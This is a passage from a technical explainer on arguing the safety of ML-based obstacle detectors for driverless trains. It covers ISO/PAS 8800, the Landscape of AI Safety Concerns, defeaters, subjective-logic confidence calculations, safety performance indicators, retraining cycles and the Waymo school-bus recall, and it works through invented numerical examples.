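- *Insufficiencies of the model.* The team examines how errors are distributed, which conditions trigger them and how well the network copes with small changes in the image.
- *Measures during operation.* For each kind of error, the team determines what share the later checks catch.
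- *Measures during design.* The team changes the training data, the model or the permitted operating conditions, and repeats the tests to see whether the change helped.

For the glare from wet rails, there is no measured failure rate, so the argument depends on the other three categories. Burton writes the inference as a formula. For every relevant property k, the team has to show that

Eₖ ≥ VTₖ and OTₖ ≥ DCₖ

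and from all of these together it infers that

1 − λ ≥ AC

Eₖ is the measured value of the property and VTₖ is its target. OTₖ is the share of related errors that the checks catch during operation, and DCₖ is the share they need to catch. λ is the component's failure rate per input, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability that it works correctly. If the train's detector is allowed to miss 1% of obstacles, AC is 0.99.

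Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and asks for evidence that makes it as small as possible. For example, a team might show that the detection rate drops by no more than three percentage points in simulated glare, and that the network's confidence is realistic, so that about 80% of objects scored at 0.8 are real. Both results are encouraging, but they are consistent with a miss rate in real glare of either 0.5% or 3%.

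Burton also warns that missed pedestrians can be harder to catch during operation than false alarms. A plausibility check examines objects that the network has detected, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses a pedestrian. Burton therefore suggests that developers may do better to train for fewer misses and tolerate occasional false alarms, which later filtering can remove.

Burton leaves the thresholds open in the worked example, a pedestrian detector, so the model helps a team organise its evidence but not decide how much is enough. Burton sees this problem across the whole field. Safety engineers have described the structure of arguments without saying how good the evidence must be, and machine-learning researchers have improved individual metrics without showing that this makes a system safer. Burton expects that for many applications no convincing argument will be possible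 unless developers restrict what the system has to do.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is a safety specification for AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It adapts ISO 26262 to faults in AI systems and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies, and includes a causal model of the kind Burton had called for.

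Developers have to write their own argument that the remaining risk in their project is acceptably low, because the specification does not list properties that would make it so. ISO considers such detailed requirements impossible because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists what this involves. Among other things, developers have to

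- trace each safety requirement on the AI to a requirement from the wider system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency,
- justify that these requirements are adequate,
- argue that their combination of measures is effective,
- analyse the data sets for shortcomings that could affect safety, and
- report the AI's known insufficiencies, and the inputs they affect, to the engineers responsible for the wider system.

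The last duty is especially useful for deficiencies without a failure rate. If a similar rule applied to trains, the network's developers would have to report the problem with wet rails even if they could not say how often it causes a miss. The engineers who draw the fault tree could then include it.

Developers still have to choose the numerical limits themselves. Hawkins applies the specification to the stop sign detector described earlier, using limits chosen for the example. Another company could choose lower limits and also claim conformity if it had a plausible justification. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, likewise point out that the specification sets no AI safety requirements that a system must fulfil. It also leaves hazard analysis to other standards.

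### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

A team can also start from the known weaknesses of AI and work towards the evidence. An AI safety concern is an underlying issue specific to AI, such as unrepresentative data, that may reduce the safety of a system. Schnitzer and colleagues built a method around such concerns, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. It has four steps:

1. *List the concerns.* AI specialists, safety engineers and railway experts start from a published list, remove what does not apply and add what is missing.
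2. *Break each concern into goals.* The team continues until each goal is specific enough to measure. "The detector is robust" is too broad, but "the detector tolerates drops of water on the lens" can work.
3. *Set verifiable requirements.* Each requirement must have a yes-or-no answer. Many are thresholds, but one could also be that a certain number of independent experts have approved the design of the model.
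4. *Apply metrics and mitigations.* The team measures, corrects what falls short and measures again until the answer to every requirement is yes.

The result is a long table that links each concern to a stage of development, a requirement and a measure. Blanks are easy to spot, as they are in the hazard record.

### One concern in detail

Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the method on the train's track detector, a network that marks every pixel of an image as track or not track. One of their concerns is that a network may do well on synthetic images but badly on real ones. Developers supplement real images with simulated, altered or AI-generated ones because real images of dangerous situations on railways are rare.

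They derive two goals from this concern. The detector should perform about equally well on real and synthetic images, and it should process both kinds similarly.

For the first goal, they use intersection over union, which compares the pixels that the network marked with the true track. Suppose the track covers 10,000 pixels and the network also marks 10,000, of which 9,000 are correct. The two areas share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so the score is 9,000/11,000, or about 0.82. The requirement is that the average scores on real and synthetic images differ by no more than a threshold ε:

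|score on real images − score on synthetic images| ≤ ε

Schnitzer and colleagues concluded that this comparison alone is not enough, because its result depends heavily on which data sets the team compares. For the second goal, they therefore record how strongly the neurons in certain layers respond to real and to synthetic images. The difference between the two response patterns must stay below another threshold.

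They leave the value of each threshold to a team of experts because no single value suits every application. If the average scores were 0.90 and 0.92, the detector would pass with a threshold of 0.03 but fail with a threshold of 0.01.

An average can also hide the problem that the requirement should reveal, as these invented scores show:

| Images | Clear weather (90% of images) | Fog (10% of images) | Average |
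|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.897 |
| Synthetic | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.895 |

The averages differ by only 0.002, so the detector would pass almost any threshold. But anyone who relied on the synthetic fog images would greatly overestimate how well the detector works in real fog. The team should therefore set a separate requirement for each condition.

Even a very high score may say little about the hazard. On straight, level track, the part beyond a distance D makes up

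(d/D)²

of the track's pixels, where d is the nearest distance in view. If the camera sees the track from 20 metres onwards, everything beyond 200 metres is only 1% of the pixels. A network that lost the track at 200 metres would still score 0.99, although the train in the earlier example needs 400 metres to stop. The missing 1% is where the train has to look for people.

### What safe.trAIn could show

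The safe.trAIn project used the Landscape for its obstacle detector. Zeller and Schnitzer go through 22 concerns and say what evidence could address each of them:

| Evidence or outcome | Concerns | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the data or the network | Biased data, wrong labels, unrepresentative data, poor division into training and test data, over- or underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | 7 |
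| Reviews and documents | Specification of the operational design domain, planning of performance requirements, development records, transparency, choice of data source, understanding of the data, model design | 7 |
| Integration practice and tests of the system | Integration, hardware, operational data | 3 |
| Mitigation not shown | Synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift | 4 |
| Not relevant | Concept drift | 1 |

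The project failed to show that it had mitigated four of the concerns. The gap between synthetic and real data can be measured, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that convincingly shows it is harmless. For corner cases, a team would need a way to find them and a reliable detector for situations that the training did not cover. During the project, the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems developed a method for detecting unfamiliar objects, but Zeller and Schnitzer still do not consider the concern resolved.

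The project did not work on uncertainty. There are published methods for detecting data drift, a change in the inputs over time, but nobody had applied them to the train.

The remaining concern is concept drift, a change in what counts as the right answer. Zeller and Schnitzer reasonably dismiss it because people will not evolve noticeably during the life of a train. People may well start crossing the tracks on new kinds of scooter, but that would probably count as data drift, which the team would still have to deal with.

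Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for 17 concerns but do not report a list of thresholds that the detector passed, so their paper does not show that the project mitigated those concerns. In Fraunhofer's final report on its part of the project, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues explain that the metrics had no defined thresholds, so the team could judge only qualitatively how much each metric contributed to the safety case. The team asked whether a goal was already proven or whether applying the metrics could plausibly address it. Showing that the metrics could plausibly address a goal is a much weaker result than proving it.

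The team also found no established way to decide how many metrics are enough. It tried to avoid counting the same evidence twice by grouping metrics that work on similar principles and treating each group as one metric, but the overlap was often hard to judge. It considered checking the metrics against the requirements of existing standards, but those requirements were too abstract.

The project did produce ways of finding specific weaknesses. One uses CLIP, an AI model that matches images with text, to label pedestrians by attributes such as age and clothing. An algorithm then looks for combinations of up to four attributes for which a detector performs much worse than average. Weiß and colleagues applied this method to a pedestrian detector and identified the five groups on which it performed worst. A team can enter such deficiencies in its fault tree. But CLIP had difficulty with less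 obvious features in real images, including posture, so the method might miss a weakness with crouching people.

The four unresolved concerns matter more than their number suggests, because all of them could affect the man crouching in fog. Real images of such people are rare, so developers are likely to rely on synthetic ones. He is also a corner case, and it would help if the train could detect when its network is uncertain about him. If fog becomes more common on the line, the operating data will drift from the training data.

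The gap also affects robustness, for which the project does have methods. Schnitzer and colleagues set a minimum score for each difficult condition, such as bad weather or dirt on the lens. They have too few real images of these conditions, so they alter ordinary images to imitate them. They acknowledge that a team has to justify that the altered images are realistic. If it can't, the robustness tests lose much of their value too.

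### Does addressing every concern mitigate the hazard?

Suppose a later project sets all the thresholds and its detector passes every one. The main hazard might still not be sufficiently mitigated.

The list of concerns may be incomplete. Zeller and Schnitzer do not claim that such lists are complete, and they recommend extending them. For instance, a list written in 2012 would not have included adversarial examples (images with tiny changes that make a network fail), because researchers first described them in deep networks in 2013.

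Many answers also depend on expert judgement. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks from their example because the train's risk analysis rated them as extremely unlikely. A document giving this argument then counts as the evidence once a team of experts approves it. The judgement may well be correct, but meeting the requirement only shows that the experts agreed.

The most serious difficulty is that the link between the thresholds and the hazard is unknown. Zeller and Schnitzer concede that it may be impossible to determine how a concern affects the safety of the whole system. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds could create false confidence and state that addressing the concerns gives no estimate of the probability of harm. To draw a conclusion about the 1% target, a team would need to know how many more people the detector misses when, say, the share of wrong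 labels rises from 1% to 2%.

The reverse inference also fails, because a network that nobody can explain may still detect nearly everyone on the track. If it misses no more than four people in 1,000 representative approaches, it meets the 1% target with 95% confidence, even if the team has done nothing about explainability. Tests can therefore support the target on their own, which the Landscape cannot do.

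The method can still show that a team looked for known problems and corrected those it found, which supports the claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. It might also justify some confidence in the detector before testing, which would reduce the number of tests needed in a Bayesian calculation. The measures for each SIL play a similar role for ordinary software, but engineers have decades of experience with software developed that way. Before the Landscape could be used like this, somebody would have to compare many detectors to find out whether those that meet more of its requirements miss fewer people.

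### Five ways to treat an unquantified deficiency

The team still has to decide what to do about the sun on the wet rails. Suppose that 3% of the obstacles the train meets appear in these conditions, and that this cause may account for 0.2 percentage points of the permitted 1% of misses. The team has five options:

| Option | Obstacles missed because of the glare | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the camera always misses | 3% | Other parts of the system have to make up for it |
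| Limit the miss rate by testing | At most 0.15% after 59 clean approaches | Perhaps a year of testing |
| Exclude the conditions from the operational design domain | At most 0.2% if the train recognises them 14 times out of 15 | Delays and cancelled journeys |
| Add independent protection | 0.15% with a radar that misses 5% of people | Equipment and more needless stops |
| Accept the deficiency | Up to 3% | More risk for people on the track |

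Assuming the worst is a good place to start because it requires only a calculation based on how often the glare occurs. The team does not need to know how often the network fails in it. If the result fits within the allowance, the team does not need to refine the number further. Here it is 15 times too high. The assumption is cautious only if the team has described the conditions correctly. If the network has the same problem with wet roads at level crossings, the true share may be much more than 3%.

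Testing replaces the assumption with a measured limit. If the detector finds the person in all 59 independent approaches, the team can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of people in these conditions, and 5% of 3% is 0.15%. This takes about a year, with ten suitable mornings a year and six sufficiently different approaches on each. The team needs new evidence whenever it retrains the network.

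Excluding the conditions is quicker to arrange, but it makes the service less reliable. The train also needs a way to recognise the glare, as it does with fog. If the network misses everyone in the glare, the train can be allowed to miss the glare on at most one occasion in 15. A company could exclude the conditions only until the tests are complete.

The team also has to show that the radar in the table misses no more than 5% of the people whom the camera misses. This may be easier than testing the camera. If the engineers can show that sunlight does not affect the radar, they can run the 59 approaches on any wet day. The results also remain valid when the developers retrain the camera's network.

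Engineers can protect people without adding another sensor. Adler and Klaes describe the order of priority in machine safety, where engineers first try to remove a hazard through the design, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings. On a railway, replacing a level crossing with a bridge keeps people off the track in any light. A bridge is expensive, but it also protects people from undiscovered weaknesses in the neural network.

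Accepting the deficiency is reasonable only if its conditions are very rare or the harm is small. The glare from wet rails is too common to accept on these grounds. But suppose the network also fails to recognise people under a tarpaulin, and they make up one obstacle in 100,000. Even if the detector misses all of them, they add only 0.001 percentage points to the miss rate. The team can record this estimate and explain why further measures would be unreasonable. It also has to keep a running total of these additions, because 200 such exceptions would add 0.2 percentage points, as much as the whole allowance for the glare.

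## What could still make the claim false, before and after release?

A safety case can be wrong even if it has a mitigation or a justified exception for every known deficiency. The team may have tested on the wrong data or left a hazard off the list, and the railway line may change once the train is in service.

The risk of the system is how often the train is likely to hit someone. Doubt about the argument is the chance that the reasoning behind that figure is mistaken. Suppose detector A has an estimated miss rate of 0.5%, but there is a 20% chance that the estimate is badly wrong and the true rate is 10%. Detector B has an estimated miss rate of 0.9%, with only a 1% chance of the same error. Their expected miss rates are

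A: 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%

B: 0.99 × 0.9% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 1.0%

Detector B is the safer choice, even though A has the better test result. Five-sixths of the misses expected from A come from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so A's developers would gain more by checking the argument than by improving the network.

### Doubt about context, evidence and inference

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, look for doubt in three parts of an argument. For the train's detector, it could arise like this:

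- *Context* is what the argument takes for granted. The safety case may assume that a fence keeps people off the line between two villages, although hikers have cut a hole in it.
- *Evidence* can be unreliable. The team may have recorded its foggy approaches with a fog machine, whose fog may blur a figure differently from the real thing.
- *Inference* is the step from the evidence to the claim. The detector may find 99.4% of the staff who pose on the track, but it doesn't follow that it will find 99.4% of the people who wander onto it. Staff mostly stand upright, while a drunk man may be lying between the rails.

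For each of these, developers can add a separate confidence argument that gives reasons to believe the assertion, lists the remaining gaps and explains why they are tolerable.

More testing removes only some of the doubt. Burton and Herd use a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow, which could apply to the train as follows:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance events in the world | Whether the next person on the track stands or crouches |
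| 2 | How precisely the data determine a probability | 20 misses in 5,000 approaches are compatible with a true rate of 0.58% |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete | All the recordings come from one mild winter |
| 4 | Whether the team understands what matters | Nobody has asked whether the colour of the ballast affects detection |

Another 5,000 approaches in the same mild winter would make the estimate at level 2 more precise but wouldn't reduce the doubt at levels 3 and 4, which is also the hardest to express as a number.

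Developers can sometimes remove a doubt by simplifying the task. Burton and Herd point out that nobody can define exactly what counts as a pedestrian, and suggest requiring a detector to find every obstacle, human or not. The train's developers would then not need to decide whether a figure under a tarpaulin counts as a person, but the train would stop needlessly more often.

### Looking for reasons to disbelieve

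Developers tend to overlook weaknesses in an argument they want to succeed. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) warn in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that the people who judge safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what they already believe. They therefore use defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate.

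*Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced the method's general framework. Developers build a positive argument, search for defeaters, and then assess the doubts that remain. This resembles eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as people raise and rule out reasons to doubt it.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. Here they are applied to the claim "the night-time test data are representative of the line":

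| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The recordings come from lit track, but much of the line is dark |
| Undermining | The evidence | The crew filled in the lighting log from memory |
| Undercutting | The inference | The lighting matches the line, but this says nothing about how people there dress or move |

### One defeater from start to finish

Suppose a reviewer raises the objection about lit track. The team compares the positions of its 400 night-time approaches with a map of the lamps and finds that 380 were near a lamp, but it expects half of the night-time obstacles on the line to be on unlit track. The reviewer is right, and the team has three ways to respond.

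The team can collect the missing evidence. In the invented operational profile used earlier, a quarter of approaches happen at night, so unlit track accounts for 12.5% of the total. If the detector finds the person in 299 independent approaches on unlit track, the team can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of people there. These misses then add at most 0.125 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The team also has to weight the lit and unlit results by their shares on the line, because pooling them would still give lit track too much weight.

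The team can accept the objection as a residual doubt only if the possible harm is small enough. If the detector missed everyone on unlit track at night, it would miss 12.5% of all obstacles, far above the 1% target. On a line where only one obstacle in 2,000 appears in such places, missing all of them would add 0.05 percentage points to the miss rate. The team could record that figure and deduct it from the allowance.

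Alternatively, the company can narrow the claim to "the night-time test data are representative of the lit sections". This is easier to support, but the claim above it still covers the whole line at night, so the dark sections would lack evidence. The company would therefore also have to install lamps on those sections, slow the train down there or stop running it there at night.

The new evidence can have defeaters too. For example, track workers may have posed for the 299 approaches in reflective trousers, which trespassers rarely wear. The team would then have to repeat at least some of the approaches with people in ordinary clothes.

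*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the most advanced AI models. It considers a safety case incomplete until its developers have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. It also recommends a way to add defeaters after release and address the most significant ones first.

Counting resolved defeaters can mislead developers about how much confidence to have in a claim. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that the developers have resolved nine of ten defeaters. The notation does not specify how much each resolved defeater should increase confidence. A team that raises two easy defeaters and resolves both scores 2|2, which looks better than another team's 9|10 even if the other team searched much harder.

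Experts also disagree about which defeaters are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) analysed two reviewers' ratings of 171 defeaters that a language model had written for a cruise control system and for the machine protection system of CERN's particle accelerator. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The lowest value is partly due to both reviewers often giving the top mark, which makes chance agreement likely. They still disagreed on 33 of the 75 explanations in that group, so one reviewer's list of serious doubts may differ considerably from another's.

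### Putting numbers on confidence

Some researchers try to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. CUBICS, the method that tracks a detector's performance by situation, uses the same idea.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply it to a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives

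belief = 2,334 / (2,334 + 106 + 2) ≈ 0.956

disbelief = 106 / 2,442 ≈ 0.043

uncertainty = 2 / 2,442 ≈ 0.001

The uncertainty is tiny because it reflects only the sample size. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues manually add more to account for doubts about data quality, which counting cones cannot measure.

The belief of 0.956 is also easy to misread as the probability that the detector is good enough. It is nearly the same as the share of cones found. The test result is strong evidence that the detector would pass a requirement to find 90% of cones and fail a requirement to find 99%, but the calculated opinion is the same in both cases.

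Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend the approach to whole arguments. Each claim and each item of evidence gets an opinion, and each link gets a rule for combining opinions. The choice of rule matters. Take two opinions, each with a belief of 0.95, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.05:

| What the two opinions are about | Rule | Belief | Uncertainty |
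|---|---|---|---|
| The same claim, with independent evidence | Cumulative fusion | 0.974 | 0.026 |
| The same claim, with overlapping evidence | Averaging fusion | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Two claims that must both be true | Multiplication | 0.934 | 0.066 |

(The last row treats a claim without evidence as equally likely to be true or false.)

Doubt about the inferences between claims also lowers confidence in the top claim. In a small example with two hazards, Herd and colleagues give each inference a belief of 0.95. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86. With more realistic evidence, it falls to 0.74, with disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.21.

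A Bayesian network instead uses ordinary probabilities, in a diagram where each claim's probability depends on the claims or facts that support it. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) combines the two approaches by defining confidence with a theory of belief and propagating it through the argument with a Bayesian network.

For the train, the network might contain only two boxes, "the night-time data are representative" and "the detector meets its target at night". Suppose the team is 80% confident that the data are representative. If they are, it considers the second claim 95% likely, and if they are not, 50% likely. Its confidence in the second claim is then

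0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

Now the team compares the test data with a month of recordings from the line and finds a good match. It thinks that representative data would match 90% of the time and unrepresentative data 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence that the data are representative rises to

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92

and its confidence in the target to about 0.92 as well.

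### Are these numbers worth having?

The usual objection is that the results look more objective than they are, because the 80%, 50% and 30% in this calculation are opinions. If another expert began with 60% instead of 80%, the first result would be 0.77 instead of 0.86, and nobody could prove either expert wrong.

The result also depends on how the doubts are related, which matters a great deal for the claim that all identified hazards are mitigated. Suppose the hazard record has twenty hazards and the team is 95% confident about each. If the doubts are independent, its confidence that all twenty are mitigated is

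0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If all the doubts come from the same source, such as a possible flaw in the data that all twenty claims rely on, the probability that every claim is true is still 0.95. If no two of the claims can be false together, it could be zero. Two experts who agree on the probability of each claim could therefore reach very different probabilities for the whole list.

Rushby (2017) reports that Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence. They varied the proposals' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results.

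Rushby replies that these methods treat a safety case as a collection of evidence and ignore its logic. He proposes checking whether the argument is sound before assessing how strong its evidence is. If the hazard "person beside the track" is missing, for example, excellent evidence about every other hazard should not make up for it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes probability one of four perspectives, alongside logical soundness, examination through defeaters, and residual risks. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) also addresses the problem of related doubts with a method that treats subclaims differently according to how dependent and diverse they are.

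This answers part of the objection, but somebody still has to judge how much the pieces of evidence depend on each other. Herd, Kelly and colleagues concede that real arguments often violate the assumption that evidence is independent, for instance when several metrics use the same data set. They also describe the effort of collecting all the necessary opinions as a practical obstacle.

The calculations are more useful for comparing improvements than for deciding whether to release the train. In the example with two boxes, better tests might raise the 95% to 99%, which would increase the confidence from 0.86 to 0.89. Better evidence that the data are representative might raise the 80% to 95%, which would increase the confidence to 0.93. The team should probably spend its money on the data, and this advice holds for a fairly wide range of opinions about the percentages. A rule that allowed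 release at 0.90 would be much harder to defend than this advice.

### Hazards that nobody listed

Defeaters and confidence calculations apply to claims that somebody has written down, but ISO 21448 also deals with scenarios that nobody has thought of. It groups scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Burton and Herd explain that developers should discover as many dangerous triggering conditions as possible and make them safe.

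Mitigating every known hazard does not limit the risk from unknown ones. Suppose twenty listed hazards together occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour, and one that nobody listed occurs 10⁻⁵ times per hour. The total is at most 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and eliminating all twenty listed hazards would reduce it by at most 1%.

Unknown causes of a known hazard are different from hazards that are missing altogether. Suppose the network has an undiscovered weakness in detecting people who carry umbrellas. If the team tests a random sample of real approaches, people with umbrellas appear in it as often as they do on the line, and the team counts the misses even though nobody knows the reason for them. The statistical bound therefore covers this weakness, whereas cut sets cover only known deficiencies.

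Even a perfectly representative test sample may not help if the team has forgotten that a passing train can injure people beside the track. Testers who count only missed obstacles on the rails would record a train's approach to those people as a success. Finding missing hazards requires a different kind of search, such as STPA, a review by track workers or a study of accidents on other lines.

A team can use records from the line to estimate how much remains to be discovered. The Good–Turing method, a standard statistical technique, estimates the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a team has logged 1,000 situations and 12 kinds appear only once, that chance is about 1.2%. Most new situations are harmless, so this is not a hazard rate, but a figure that stays high after months of recording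 is a good reason to delay release.

Burton and Herd think a convincing argument is possible if either the system or its environment and task are well understood. If all of these are highly uncertain, they consider such an argument inconceivable with the methods available in 2023. They recommend restricting the operating conditions at first and relaxing the limits as evidence accumulates. The train, for example, could start on a fenced section of track in daylight.

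### Watching the claims in service

After release, the team can check its claims against what happens on the line. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may no longer be true. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading ones, such as the number of low-confidence detections.

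A train needs leading indicators because accidents and misses are too rare to give a timely warning. The fleet described earlier meets about 57 obstacles a year. If its miss rate rose from 1% to 3%, the expected number of misses would rise from 0.6 to 1.7 a year, but there would still be an 18% chance of a year with no misses.

Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), a set of company slides, links indicators to fault trees. Engineers record the time between violations and use it to estimate how often each event in the tree occurs. They can check the estimates for intermediate events sooner than those for collisions, because intermediate events are more common. For the train, a suitable event would be "the radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not".

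In simulation, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues know where every cone is, so their monitor can count an image as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. It updates confidence in the claim after every ten images. Good results raise confidence gradually, while a violation lowers it at once by moving belief to disbelief. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this over ordinary Bayesian updating so that violations prompt corrective action quickly, which makes the resulting number more useful as an alarm than as a probability.

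The monitor counts an image without cones as a success. On a train processing ten images a second, an hour of empty track would therefore add 36,000 successes and remove nearly all the uncertainty, even though the detector had not found a single person. The team should count only approaches with an obstacle. A train in service also has no list of the true obstacles. It can record disagreements between the camera and the radar, but if both miss someone, the indicator won't reveal it.

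Indicators can also detect data drift, the change in inputs for which safe.trAIn did not apply a method. Edge Case Research proposes comparing the planned and actual operating conditions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With the miss rates from the invented profile, it gives these results:

| Conditions | Clear day | Night | Fog | Divergence from plan | Obstacles missed |
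|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0 | 0.89% |
| More night journeys | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.025 | 0.97% |
| More fog | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.072 | 1.87% |
| Summer | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.135 | 0.28% |

The largest change makes the train safer, so the team cannot tell from the divergence alone whether drift is dangerous. Edge Case Research acknowledges that there is no clear way to choose a safe value. The team should also recalculate the miss rate for the new conditions, though this works only for conditions it has measured.

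### Retraining and the safety case

Railway companies traditionally update safety-related software at intervals of months or years, because each reassessment takes a long time. According to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, networks are likely to need more frequent updates for reasons including problems that emerge in service, changes on the line and new legal requirements.

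The safe.trAIn project planned a cycle that renews the evidence along with the network:

1. The train monitors itself, records unfamiliar situations and switches to a safe state if it cannot handle one.
2. Engineers add the recordings to the data, check the labels and retrain the network.
3. They test the network alone, then with the other software in simulation, and then on the train's real hardware.
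4. In field tests, the new version first runs in shadow mode, in which it processes real images but cannot operate the brakes. It controls the train only in a later series of tests.
5. The results go into the safety case, and independent assessors examine it before release.

At the same time, the engineers update the hazard analysis and the component fault and deficiency trees. For instance, if new recordings reveal a weakness with umbrellas, they add it to the tree as a deficiency, which may create new cut sets that need mitigations.

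Shadow mode provides realistic data, but it is slow to gather data on missed obstacles. At 57 obstacles a year, the fleet would need more than five years to meet 299, so the team still has to stage approaches for each new version. Shadow mode is much better for measuring false alarms, because they can occur during any hour on the line.

The 2023 paper describes a plan but reports no results from running the cycle. It leaves open which measurements would reveal unsafe behaviour, how to adapt the safety case automatically when operating conditions change, and how much earlier evidence assessors can reuse. Old test results do not apply to a retrained network, but evidence about the radar or the brakes may remain valid if the update did not affect them or how they are used.

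### A recall over stopped school buses

American regulators can treat faulty driving software as a safety defect, and a company can carry out a recall by updating the software. In December 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, filed a recall because its cars could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Children may be crossing the road then. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an investigation in October.

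Waymo had already updated the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations afterward. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

A stopped school bus is a foreseeable hazard on an American street, and the update was in place to mitigate it, but the later violations cast doubt on whether it was sufficient. Tests that repeat the original incidents can show that an update works in those situations, but they may not cover others, such as a bus stopped on the far side of a wide road or behind a parked lorry.

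The reports from Austin also came from outside the company. A car that does not recognise a bus's signals may record an uneventful journey, so the company's indicator could miss the violation. A railway could ask signallers, track workers and drivers of other trains to report anyone they see on the line, and compare their reports with what the detector recorded.
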